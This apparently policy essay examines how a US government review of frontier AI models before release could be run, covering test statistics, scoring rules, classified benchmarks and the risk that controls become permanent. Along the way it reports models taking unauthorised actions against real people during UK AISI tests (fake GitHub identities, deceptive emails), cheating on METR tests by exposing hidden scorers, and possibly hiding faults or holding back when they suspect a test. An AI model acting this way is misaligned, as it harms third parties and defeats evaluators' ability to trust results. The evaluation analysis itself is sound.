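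Government testers can also cause incidents. Nolan reports that during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, and GPT‑5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it is building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner. Official testers should therefore follow the same containment rules as developers.

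To protect trade secrets, the framework would have to name who may see the model and set a date for deleting copies and notes. It should also limit how officials can use the information. A company will be more open about a weakness if it knows that the department buying its software won't use the disclosure in contract talks.

### Who tests and who decides?

Testing a model is a different job from deciding whether it should be released. Testers answer factual questions, such as how often the model writes a working attack, while decision-makers judge how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of release. If one office does both, it can slant its findings to fit the decision it prefers, and outsiders can't tell whether a delay came from the evidence or from politics. CAISI has recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, which adds to this worry.

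If different people run the tests and make the decision, handing over the results takes up days of a short review, and an official who never saw the tests may misread them. One solution would be to require a signed technical report that the deciding official can overrule only in writing.

Proposals differ on who would do the testing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have put a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has staff who can handle secret material. Private testers could add capacity that the government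 lacks, but they may be reluctant to upset the few companies that would need their services. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

OpenAI's plan separates testing from the release decision, but it leaves that decision to developers, who lose money by waiting. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. An elected government has a better claim than a company to accept risks on the public's behalf, but the summer's events show why companies want limits on a minister's discretion.

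The process also needs a way to choose trusted partners. De Mooy thinks this is the least examined part of the process and possibly the most important. She says roughly 100 organisations have access, with no published criteria for joining them. Under the order, officials should help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models "where appropriate", but the order doesn't explain how to choose between them. Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out of the framework may find it harder to become trusted partners themselves. Published criteria would make it easier to see whether officials were using access as a reward. The criteria could include how many people depend on the software or services an organisation runs, and whether it can keep the model secure.

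### What can the review conclude?

De Mooy wants every review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, with written reasons tied to published standards. A workable set could be as short as this:

| Outcome | Evidence it needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | A record of the tests, the versions and the effort testers put in, with results below the threshold | Release on the planned date |
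| Release with conditions | A confirmed flaw that limits on users or features would contain | Release, with a date for reviewing each condition |
| Delay until a named fix | A confirmed flaw, the harm it would allow, and a pass mark for the retest | Release once the model meets the pass mark |
| Refusal | Serious harm that the best available safeguards don't prevent and that existing models don't already make possible | Restriction under a law that the decision names |

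"No finding" means only that the testers found nothing above the threshold, so the record has to show how thoroughly they tested. When an assessment delays a release, the pass mark matters most, because without one the developer can't tell when it has done enough and officials can keep asking for more. Anthropic had no published pass mark to meet in June when it trained the classifier that blocked Amazon's jailbreak.

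Comparing a model with those already available, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, seems fair. But if officials compare each model only with the one before, small increases in risk could add up to one they would never have approved all at once. Fixing the baseline for a year or two would reduce that problem, though officials would have to update it sooner if a dangerous open model appeared.

Outcomes also depend on clear definitions of harm. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's blueprint for basing several duties on the term "severe risk" without defining it. The August framework also relies on "national security risk" without defining it, and no public account of the framework lists the possible outcomes.

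### Who receives the results?

The developer needs enough detail to reproduce a flaw and fix it. De Mooy would also give the developer a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with only narrow deletions for national security, because a company can't contest a decision it doesn't understand. The order doesn't guarantee that a developer will even be told its model's score.

She proposes unclassified summaries for Congress. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. It would also get prompt notice of any restriction and the reasons for it. None of this would reveal a test question or a jailbreak. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

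De Mooy also mentions reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. But CAISI published its findings on GLM‑5.2 in July, so any such instruction can't have covered every model.

A framework should also require developers to report incidents, including those that happen before release. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but according to Axios, American state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI's blueprint might not have covered that incident either, because it calls for reports on incidents involving deployed models, and the main model was internal. The FRONTIER Act goes further and would count a developer's loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets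 this as covering any model that breaks out of its test sandbox.

Even a seemingly simple term like "critical" can be hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of a critical incident that companies must report.

### A 30-day review, day by day

Suppose a company plans to give a new model, Larch, to trusted partners on day 31 and to the public some weeks later. The model, test results and rules in this example are invented. The last column compares each step with the executive order and with what people familiar with the August framework told reporters. "Undefined" means that no public account describes a rule, though the secret text may contain one.

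| Day | What happens | Order and August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Larch crosses a public computing screen. It scores above the threshold in a three-day classified test, and the NSA director designates it a covered model. | The order provides for the test and the designation. Public screen undefined. |
| 1 | The company supplies a near-final version and an unguarded one. The clock starts when both work. | Officials want a near-final version. Unguarded version and start of the clock undefined. |
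| 2–3 | Testers check that Larch can't reach the internet. They run an older model to find faults in their equipment. | Secure storage and access logs reported. Containment during tests undefined. |
| 4–8 | The unguarded version writes working attacks on 31 of 40 test programs. The near-final version refuses all 40 requests. | The order makes the benchmarking process classified. Other tests undefined. |
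| 9 | A tester splits an attack into harmless-looking questions about code. The near-final version produces a working attack in 46 of 200 attempts. | What counts as a finding is undefined. |
| 10–11 | A second team repeats the test and succeeds in 41 of 200 attempts. | Undefined |
| 12 | The testers send a written finding to the company and the deciding official. | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate". |
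| 13 | The official chooses a delay until a named fix. The pass mark is no successes in 300 attempts, with at most 2% of harmless coding requests blocked. | Deciding official, outcomes and pass mark undefined. |
| 14–20 | The company trains a classifier that reads whole conversations instead of single messages. | Whether the clock keeps running is undefined. |
| 21 | The company submits the fix. The fingerprint shows that the model underneath hasn't changed, so testers repeat only the safeguard tests. | Undefined |
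| 22–25 | None of 300 attempts succeeds. The classifier blocks 1.4% of harmless requests. | Undefined |
| 26–27 | The testers report, and the official allows release on condition that the company submits Larch again before giving it new tools. | Undefined |
| 30 | The government publishes the length and outcome of the review. | Undefined |

The retest gives reasonable evidence that the fix works against this trick. If the trick still worked 1% of the time, testers would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts. They could still have missed a different trick.

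The schedule is tight. The decision on day 27 comes 18 days after the finding on day 9, so the review would overrun if the testers found the flaw after day 12. In the real dispute over Fable 5, 18 days also passed between the directive and the end of the controls, though that included negotiations as well as a fix. Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day limit, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At this pace, that limit would not leave time for even one fix. The 90 days in the May draft would have allowed for a flaw found as late as day 72.

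If the retest had failed on day 25, the company would have had five days left, too few for another week-long fix. The official might then let partners have Larch without the risky feature while work continued, or ask for more time. The rules would have to state in advance whether an extension is possible and who can grant it.

The result in the example also depends on whether officials judge a model with or without its safeguards, which they have to decide before any testing starts. By day 8, the testers knew that Larch could write working attacks on most of the programs once its safeguards were off. The official in the example accepts this as long as the safeguards hold. An official who judged models without their safeguards would have refused the release then, and no classifier could have changed that decision. Anthropic and the government disagreed about much the same question in June,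 and the published parts of the August framework don't settle it.

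## Would the tests give the same answer twice?

A government could set every step of a review in advance, follow each one exactly, and still get different results from the same model in different weeks. If a model scores near a threshold, a few extra successes on the tests could delay its release by a month.

A test is repeatable if the same team gets about the same result by running it again. It is reproducible if another team gets about the same result by following the written method. It is valid if the result predicts what officials want to know, which here is how much harm the model could do. A repeatable test can still be invalid. For example, a model might get the same score every time on a quiz about security terms, but that score would be a poor guide to whether the model could break into a bank's computers.

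### Chance and the pass mark

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. The AI Security Institute's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version completed it in six of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts each are too few to establish that the newer version was better. If both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, about a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap of three or more. The newer version probably was better, though, since it also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had passed.

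Suppose officials decide that a model is dangerous if it completes a certain attack at least half the time, and a new model completes it in 12 of 20 runs. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the model's true success rate, and works well with small numbers of runs:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 successes in 20 runs, the interval is about 39% to 78%, so the true rate could easily be below the 50% mark. For 120 successes in 200, the same share, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%, all of it above the mark. With 20 runs, the whole interval is above 50% only if at least 15 succeed, and below 50% only if five or fewer do. A result of six to 14 successes doesn't settle which side of the mark the true rate is on.

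If officials ignored the interval and only counted successes, two careful teams could easily disagree. If a model's true success rate is 60%, each team has about a 13% chance of seeing fewer than ten successes in 20 runs, so the teams would reach opposite verdicts about 22% of the time. With 200 runs each, they would disagree less than 1% of the time.

Retests make this worse. A developer that could take the 20-run test three times, and needed to pass only once, would have about a one in three chance of getting this model through. Officials should therefore add the new runs to the old ones instead of starting again, unless the developer has changed the model.

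Time can limit the number of extra runs more than money does. In Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated network, OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to succeed, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At that rate, 200 runs would cost about $34,000 and take more than four months if testers did them one after another. To finish sooner, testers would have to build many copies of the network and run them at once. UK AISI must have done some runs in parallel, because it completed 12 in four days.

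Even 200 runs of one attack measure only how good the model is at that attack. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a statistical report for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), addresses this problem. According to the blog Future Ethics, it criticises evaluators for treating accuracy on a benchmark's own questions as accuracy in general, and for calculating confidence intervals that don't match the figure being estimated.

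A perfectly repeatable test can still give an imprecise estimate of how a model would do on other attacks. Suppose a model always completes six of a benchmark's ten attacks and never completes the other four. Running each attack twenty times will give 120 successes in 200 every time. But to estimate how the model would do on other attacks, officials have a sample of only ten, and the interval for six out of ten is about 31% to 83%. More runs of the same ten attacks would not narrow it.

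### Effort, computing budget and tools

A model that fails a test may have needed a better prompt, more time or a tool it didn't have. Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance, and two teams can differ a lot in how much of it they do.

UK AISI deals with part of this problem by plotting scores on The Last Ones against the number of tokens each model used, up to 100 million. However, it ran several older models 15 times up to 10 million tokens and only five times up to 100 million, so its results for those models are least certain at the larger budgets, where they had the best chance of succeeding.

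GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports UK AISI's caveat that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A standing process could compare models on one fixed budget, then raise the budget to see whether the score keeps rising. If it is still rising when the testers run out of time, they should report it as a minimum for the model's ability, not the limit.

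Test results also depend on the software around a model. On a coding benchmark, OpenAI reported 91.9% for GPT‑5.6 Sol in a mode that splits work among several copies of the model, and 88.8% without it, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, so Sol's lead was either about four points or less than one. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to running Sol in the company's own coding software. This kind of help should improve performance, but it also makes the result depend partly on how much help the developer chooses to give.

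### Scoring rules

Mythos Preview could pass or fail a 50% threshold on The Last Ones, depending on how officials scored its ten attempts. It finished the attack in 30% of attempts, which would fail, but completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, which would pass. Officials could also ask only whether it ever succeeded, since an attacker who can try repeatedly may need just one success. The result would then depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

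METR ran into a more extreme version of this problem when it estimated how long a task, measured in human working hours, GPT‑5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

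| How METR treated cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The choice of rule also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Over 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both.

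A review could make such a result more repeatable by sticking to one rule, but that rule might still be the wrong one. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if officials want to know whether a model can do honest software work. But if they are worried about hacking, a model that breaks into its own test has shown some of the skill that worries them. They would do better to report both scores.

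Two teams with the same rule might also catch different amounts of cheating. The AI Security Institute treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may miss some attempts. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still concluded, from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task and on information Anthropic supplied (METR, 2026). These judgements may well be right, but another team with only the models could not reproduce them.

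### Faulty, leaked and worn-out tests

Even METR's task set, one of the best-known measures of AI ability, has contained mistakes. When METR (2026) revised the 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed 53 others, two-fifths of the total, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a network AISI built to follow standard defensive practices. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. GPT‑6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The older GPT‑6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated equipment fault ended its twelfth. Chance is not much of a concern here, since the 95% Wilson interval for a success rate of 12 out of 12 is about 76% to 100%.

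But a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended. The models had no login details, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold, according to Thesis9. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside, and weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. Repeating the test would not have revealed the error, because it affected every run. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

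The error makes it a little harder to judge whether the models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI says a model can reach it by devising and carrying out new "end-to-end" attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. UK AISI says its results support the Critical rating. The models found their own route and built their own tools, which is most of what the definition requires, but an end-to-end attack would normally include gaining access to the target.

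Setup errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI once accidentally gave a model a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model tried so hard to cheat that it set off a security alert. A less persistent model would simply have failed, and testers might have taken the failure as reassuring.

Leaked test questions, by contrast, raise scores. If a model has seen the answers during training, its score partly measures memory. The Hugging Face break-in created this risk when OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, where later models could learn from it.

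Tests also become too easy as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer, but models beat it the first time UK AISI ran them on it. A standing process will need new tests regularly, which means officials can't directly compare a new model's score with last year's. Running an older model on each new test, as UK AISI did with GPT‑5.6 Sol, helps relate the new scores to the old ones.

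### Do the results predict harm?

Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so it can't show whether the models would avoid detection on a real network. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to search. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. But Thesis9 reports that the institute regards the results as a "floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

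Another team's tests of GPT‑6 Astra give some idea of how much the choice of test matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, and solved none in the top "elite" category. An official who saw only these figures would probably be less alarmed than one who saw 11 successes out of 11.

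Both teams found that GPT‑6 Astra was much better than GPT‑5.6 Sol, which scored between 14% and 17% on Irregular's first three levels. Tests seem to give more consistent results on which of two models is better than on how dangerous either one is. Irregular's difficulty levels also don't match how the models performed, since GPT‑6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol's scores rose slightly with each level. This could be chance, or the tasks that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models. Either way, it would be risky to write a threshold such as "solves a hard challenge" into a rule.

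#### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, is a different problem for validity because the model might behave differently with real users. In 96% of cases in one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

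A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure the more worrying case by examining the model's internal computations for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audits, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair because officials can't correct a score for awareness if they don't know whether it makes the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

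A model's awareness of being tested casts more doubt on its failures than on its successes. A model can't fake a successful break-in, so the Zero Energy results hold whether or not the models suspected a test. But a model that fails to break in might have held back on purpose. Similarly, good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, even if the model thought nothing was real. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs during UK AISI's July tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often decided that its targets were simulated, but for reasons that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where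 it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model writes about being in a simulation.

The number of runs mattered here too. If the model's true rate of misbehavior was nine in 43 runs, a team that ran the test only ten times would have had about a 10% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

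Testers could run each task in two versions, one plainly artificial and one as realistic as possible, and report the difference. But with suspicion at 96%, they may struggle to make a version the model doesn't suspect. Reassuring results are also becoming harder to interpret. In its June evaluation, METR wrote that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to hide them. It thought outsiders could not tell whether this had happened by running the usual tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

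### Official guidance and the classified benchmark

In January 2026 CAISI and NIST published a draft guide to good practice for comment, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests were "only beginning to emerge". The guide is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, though CAISI expects to write others. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers presented findings on how reliable AI agents are, which they considered directly relevant to the draft.

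In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, released a best-practice document with similar limits. The document does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or how to interpret results. It leaves problems specific to testing agents, such as how to design their tools and sandboxes, to other guides. Officials in June were worried about hacking by agents and broken safeguards, so this guidance would have helped them only a little.

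Classifying the executive order's hacking benchmark stops developers from training their models on the questions and keeps working attack methods away from criminals. It also lets testers use what intelligence agencies know about real attacks, which could make the test more valid.

Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a classified benchmark. METR and UK AISI both published the faults in their tests, so readers could adjust their conclusions. A classified benchmark probably has faults too, but a developer that failed because of a scoring error might never learn of the error. Officials could also change the threshold between one company's model and the next without outsiders noticing.

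Test questions can be secret without being classified. According to Defense One (2026), NIST has a voluntary programme that tests models on data developers don't see in advance, using common metrics and scoring. The programme began with image analysis in fields such as genomics, so it isn't a substitute for the hacking benchmark, but the same approach could work for less sensitive hacking tasks.

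The government could keep the questions classified and still publish the number of runs, the computing budget, the rule on cheating and the confidence interval. A second team with security clearances, perhaps at one of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, could repeat a sample of the tests. Officials could publish old questions once they had replaced them. With those checks, a classified benchmark seems a reasonable way to decide which models need a full review. It would be a poor basis for refusing a release if nobody outside the team that ran it could examine the result.

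### How much proof should each decision need?

The right standard depends on how much harm a mistake would do. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for GPT‑6 Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level from early tests. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a precaution that still lets most people use the model. It would be far too low a standard for refusing release, because testers can't rule out anything if they do too few runs.

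For a test with a 50% mark, the standards for each possible outcome of a review might look like this:

| Outcome | Suggested standard |
|---|---|
| No finding | The whole interval is below the mark, and the score has stopped rising with more computing |
| Release with conditions | The interval includes the mark, so testers can't rule out the danger |
| Delay until a named fix | A second team has reproduced a specific, harmful flaw |
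| Refusal | The whole interval is above the mark on more than one kind of test, a second team agrees, and the tests resemble real attacks with the safeguards on |

By these standards, a model that succeeded in 12 of 20 runs could be released with conditions while testers did more runs. GPT‑6.2 Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy would not justify refusing its release, because UK AISI tested the model with its safeguards off and no defenders on the network.

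Unlike a success rate, a jailbreak can be proved with one working example, which a second team can usually check within days. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would have easily met that part of the standard, since Anthropic accepted that it worked. But Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether it gave attackers anything they didn't already have, and repeating the test could not have settled that.

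## Do temporary controls become permanent?

OpenAI accepted the limited preview of GPT‑5.6 but objected to making the arrangement the long-term default. Better tests would not resolve that objection, because even an accurate and fair review can outlast the emergency that led to it.

A temporary control can become permanent simply because the order stays in force. Lutnick could have kept the licence requirement on Fable 5 after Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, for example. A control can also widen, as it would if officials used a process built to measure hacking to influence what models say about politics. Or it can turn into an expectation, where no order remains in force but each developer clears its release with officials because the last one did. Sources described a call in which Lutnick warned Altman against releasing GPT‑5.6 without approval from government agencies, according to Tom's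 Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). A developer that has heard about such a call may seek approval without being warned itself. Expectations are also hard to undo because Congress can't repeal them.

### The warnings of June 2026

Kristian Stout, director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), responded to the executive order on 2 June, the day Trump signed it. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing but thought a review with classified benchmarks and final federal determinations could "grow teeth later". He warned that a future administration might use it to pressure developers over lawful content, draw them into surveillance the law doesn't allow, or slow the release of defensive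 tools.

Ten days later, a government directive forced a model off the market, but it relied on export-control law, which the order had not changed. The directive therefore showed that officials were willing to use legal compulsion, but not that the voluntary review had become mandatory.

Stout also doubted that each release added enough danger to justify a review, because models seemed to improve at hacking in small steps. That argument looks less convincing after UK AISI's tests on Zero Energy. GPT‑5.6 Sol never solved it, but two later OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

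Just after the directive, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, wrote *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* with Adam Thierer (Chilson and Thierer, 2026). They compared the directive to a food regulator suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk. They objected to hanging "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head", and thought there was now a precedent for blocking a release and requiring a licence. They also predicted that companies would delay new models for fear of the same treatment. The largest developers have released several models since, so any such effect can't have been drastic, though nobody outside the companies knows the dates they originally planned.

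The other prediction was that the export controls would end and Anthropic would then propose formal licensing to replace them. The controls ended within three weeks, and Anthropic has kept calling for a legal power to stop dangerous releases. But Amodei had already called for that power two days before the directive, so the directive did not prompt the proposal.

In a July article for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) shared Dean Ball's complaint that nobody knew what the government required before a release. Londoño dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but thinks it at least offers reasons, some predictability and a chance to appeal. If he is right, the government is setting a precedent without a standard, which is especially easy to extend to new cases because nobody can show that they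 fall outside it.

### Why a control might outlast its reason

Officials tend to get more blame for harm they let through than for benefits they delayed. If an official clears a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, there will be hearings. But hardly anyone will connect a hack on a hospital to an official's decision to hold a model back for a month, even if the model would have found the flaw the hackers used.

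This can greatly change the length of a review. In the earlier illustration, avoiding an expected loss of $50 million justified about 17 days of delay at $3 million a day. An official who felt all of that loss but only a tenth of the cost of delay would accept about 167 days.

Regulators probably face less pressure to be cautious about AI than about medicines, the usual example. Patients rarely know which unapproved drug would have helped them, but the developers of a delayed AI model know exactly what they are losing, and they are rich and well connected. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) observed that the order Trump declined to sign in May disclaimed any mandatory authority and "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls".

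Reviews also create jobs and budgets. Once the government has testers, secure computers and a classified benchmark, one more review costs it little. Congress will ask the people who run the reviews whether reviews are still necessary, and few of them will recommend closing their own office. This is awkward for supporters of a standing process, because the experienced staff who make reviews quicker and more accurate would also have a reason to keep them going.

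#### Do large developers gain?

Large developers might come to like a review they first resisted. They can afford lawyers with security clearances and already know the officials, while a newcomer starts with neither. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that big companies confident of their access may gain more from shaping officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law. The article also points out that the order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have a model before anyone else. In theory, a developer and the government could restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

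The secrecy of the August framework adds to the advantage. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers when they previewed the framework. A company that has seen the rules can plan its next model around them, and it has less reason than its rivals to want them published or replaced.

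But delay also costs the leading developers money. Dean Ball, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), argues that developers earn high margins on a model only for the short time before competitors catch up, and every week of delay reduces that time. He adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only a hundred government-approved companies. A large developer therefore gains from a review only if it hurts rivals more.

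That is most likely when the review is short, predictable and hard for newcomers to enter, and least likely when officials approve customers one at a time. OpenAI's position fits this fairly well, since it asked for the first kind of process and complained about the second. But a company could also take that position because it thought testing was useful and the June arrangement was badly run.

#### Who has to decide to stop?

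A control without an end date continues until someone acts to end it. Congress tried to address this in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it. Congress is also supposed to vote every six months on whether to continue each emergency.

*Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025), an article in the politics newsletter The Preamble, explains why this has had so little effect. Presidents renew the emergencies, and Congress has almost never held the six-monthly votes. Lawmakers meant to be able to end an emergency by a majority vote of both chambers, but the Supreme Court ruled that method unconstitutional in 1983. The president can now veto their decision, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In 2019, majorities in both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution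 and the emergency continued. No public account of Executive Order 14409 mentions even a yearly renewal.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs combined several of these mechanisms in *Crisis and Leviathan*, his 1987 book on the growth of the American government. In a war or depression, the public demands action and the government takes on new powers. When the crisis passes, it gives up some of them but not all, so it enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. Higgs called this the ratchet effect.

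The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, says crises leave behind new bureaus, larger budgets and a change in what people think a government should do. That change in attitudes explains why voters don't insist on a full return to the old arrangements. The book's publisher, the Independent Institute, says successive crises wear away the traditional barriers to the government's growth.

Showing a ratchet requires comparing government after a crisis with what it would have been without the crisis, not just with what it was before. Suppose a government spends 10% of national income before a war, 40% during it and 20% afterwards. If the share would have reached 20% by then anyway, the war had no lasting effect on spending.

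The economist Tyler Cowen criticised Higgs on roughly these grounds, in a passage that Bryan Caplan discussed on Econlib (2014). Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet its government became one of the largest in the developed world. Many Western governments were also growing before the First World War, and they grew again in the 1970s after a calm and prosperous decade. Caplan replied that Sweden had not really escaped the crisis, because government's share of its economy rose by 25 percentage points during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that this supported his case, because the wartime rise did not push Sweden off its longer-run trend.

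Cowen seems to have the stronger argument on spending, though one reader pointed out that the trend depends on the starting date. Higgs objected in the comments that the discussion had little to do with his claim. He has long argued that a government's growth includes the scope of its powers, which can't be measured as neatly as spending. That is a fair defence, but it makes his theory much harder to test. More recently, *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak, 2025) discusses evidence for the ratchet and the influence of institutions on the size of the public sector.

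Reviewing AI models costs very little compared with a national budget, so we can't learn much from spending figures about whether review will last. The history of particular controls is more useful.

### Controls that stayed

The power behind Lutnick's directive began as a wartime measure. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces it to 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. Congress added civilian goods in 1942. After the war it declared a general policy of ending emergency controls, but it kept extending this one, at first because foreign demand for scarce American goods was pushing up prices at home. By 1949 it was keeping the controls because of the Soviet Union. The law passed that year was due to lapse in 1951, but Congress kept renewing it for almost two decades.

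Congress later let its export-control laws expire several times, and presidents kept the system running by declaring emergencies. The system ran on emergency powers from 1994 to 2018, except for ten months in 2000 and 2001. Congress then passed a new law with no expiry date.

Even the new law did not end the emergency declared in 2001. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024) explains that a few sanctions provisions of the old law still depend on the emergency. A U.S. House of Representatives document of the same title (2026) records another renewal in August 2026, eight years after the new law.

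The controls persisted, but Congress loosened them three times. In 1969 it replaced a near-embargo on communist countries with a milder system and required officials to tell exporters why they had refused a licence. It loosened the rules again in 1977 and 1979. A permanent control can therefore become fairer over time, especially if the companies it covers can show lawmakers what it costs them.

Patent secrecy followed a similar path. In 1917 Congress let the government keep inventions secret during the First World War, and that power ended with the war. Congress revived it in 1940 as another temporary measure, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made it permanent. The main difference the second time was that a new danger, the Cold War, had arrived before officials gave up the power. Secrecy orders normally last a year and officials can renew them, but until the late 1970s most needed no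 renewal because the national emergency President Truman declared during the Korean War was still legally in force. About 6,000 orders were in effect in the early 2020s.

### Controls that lapsed

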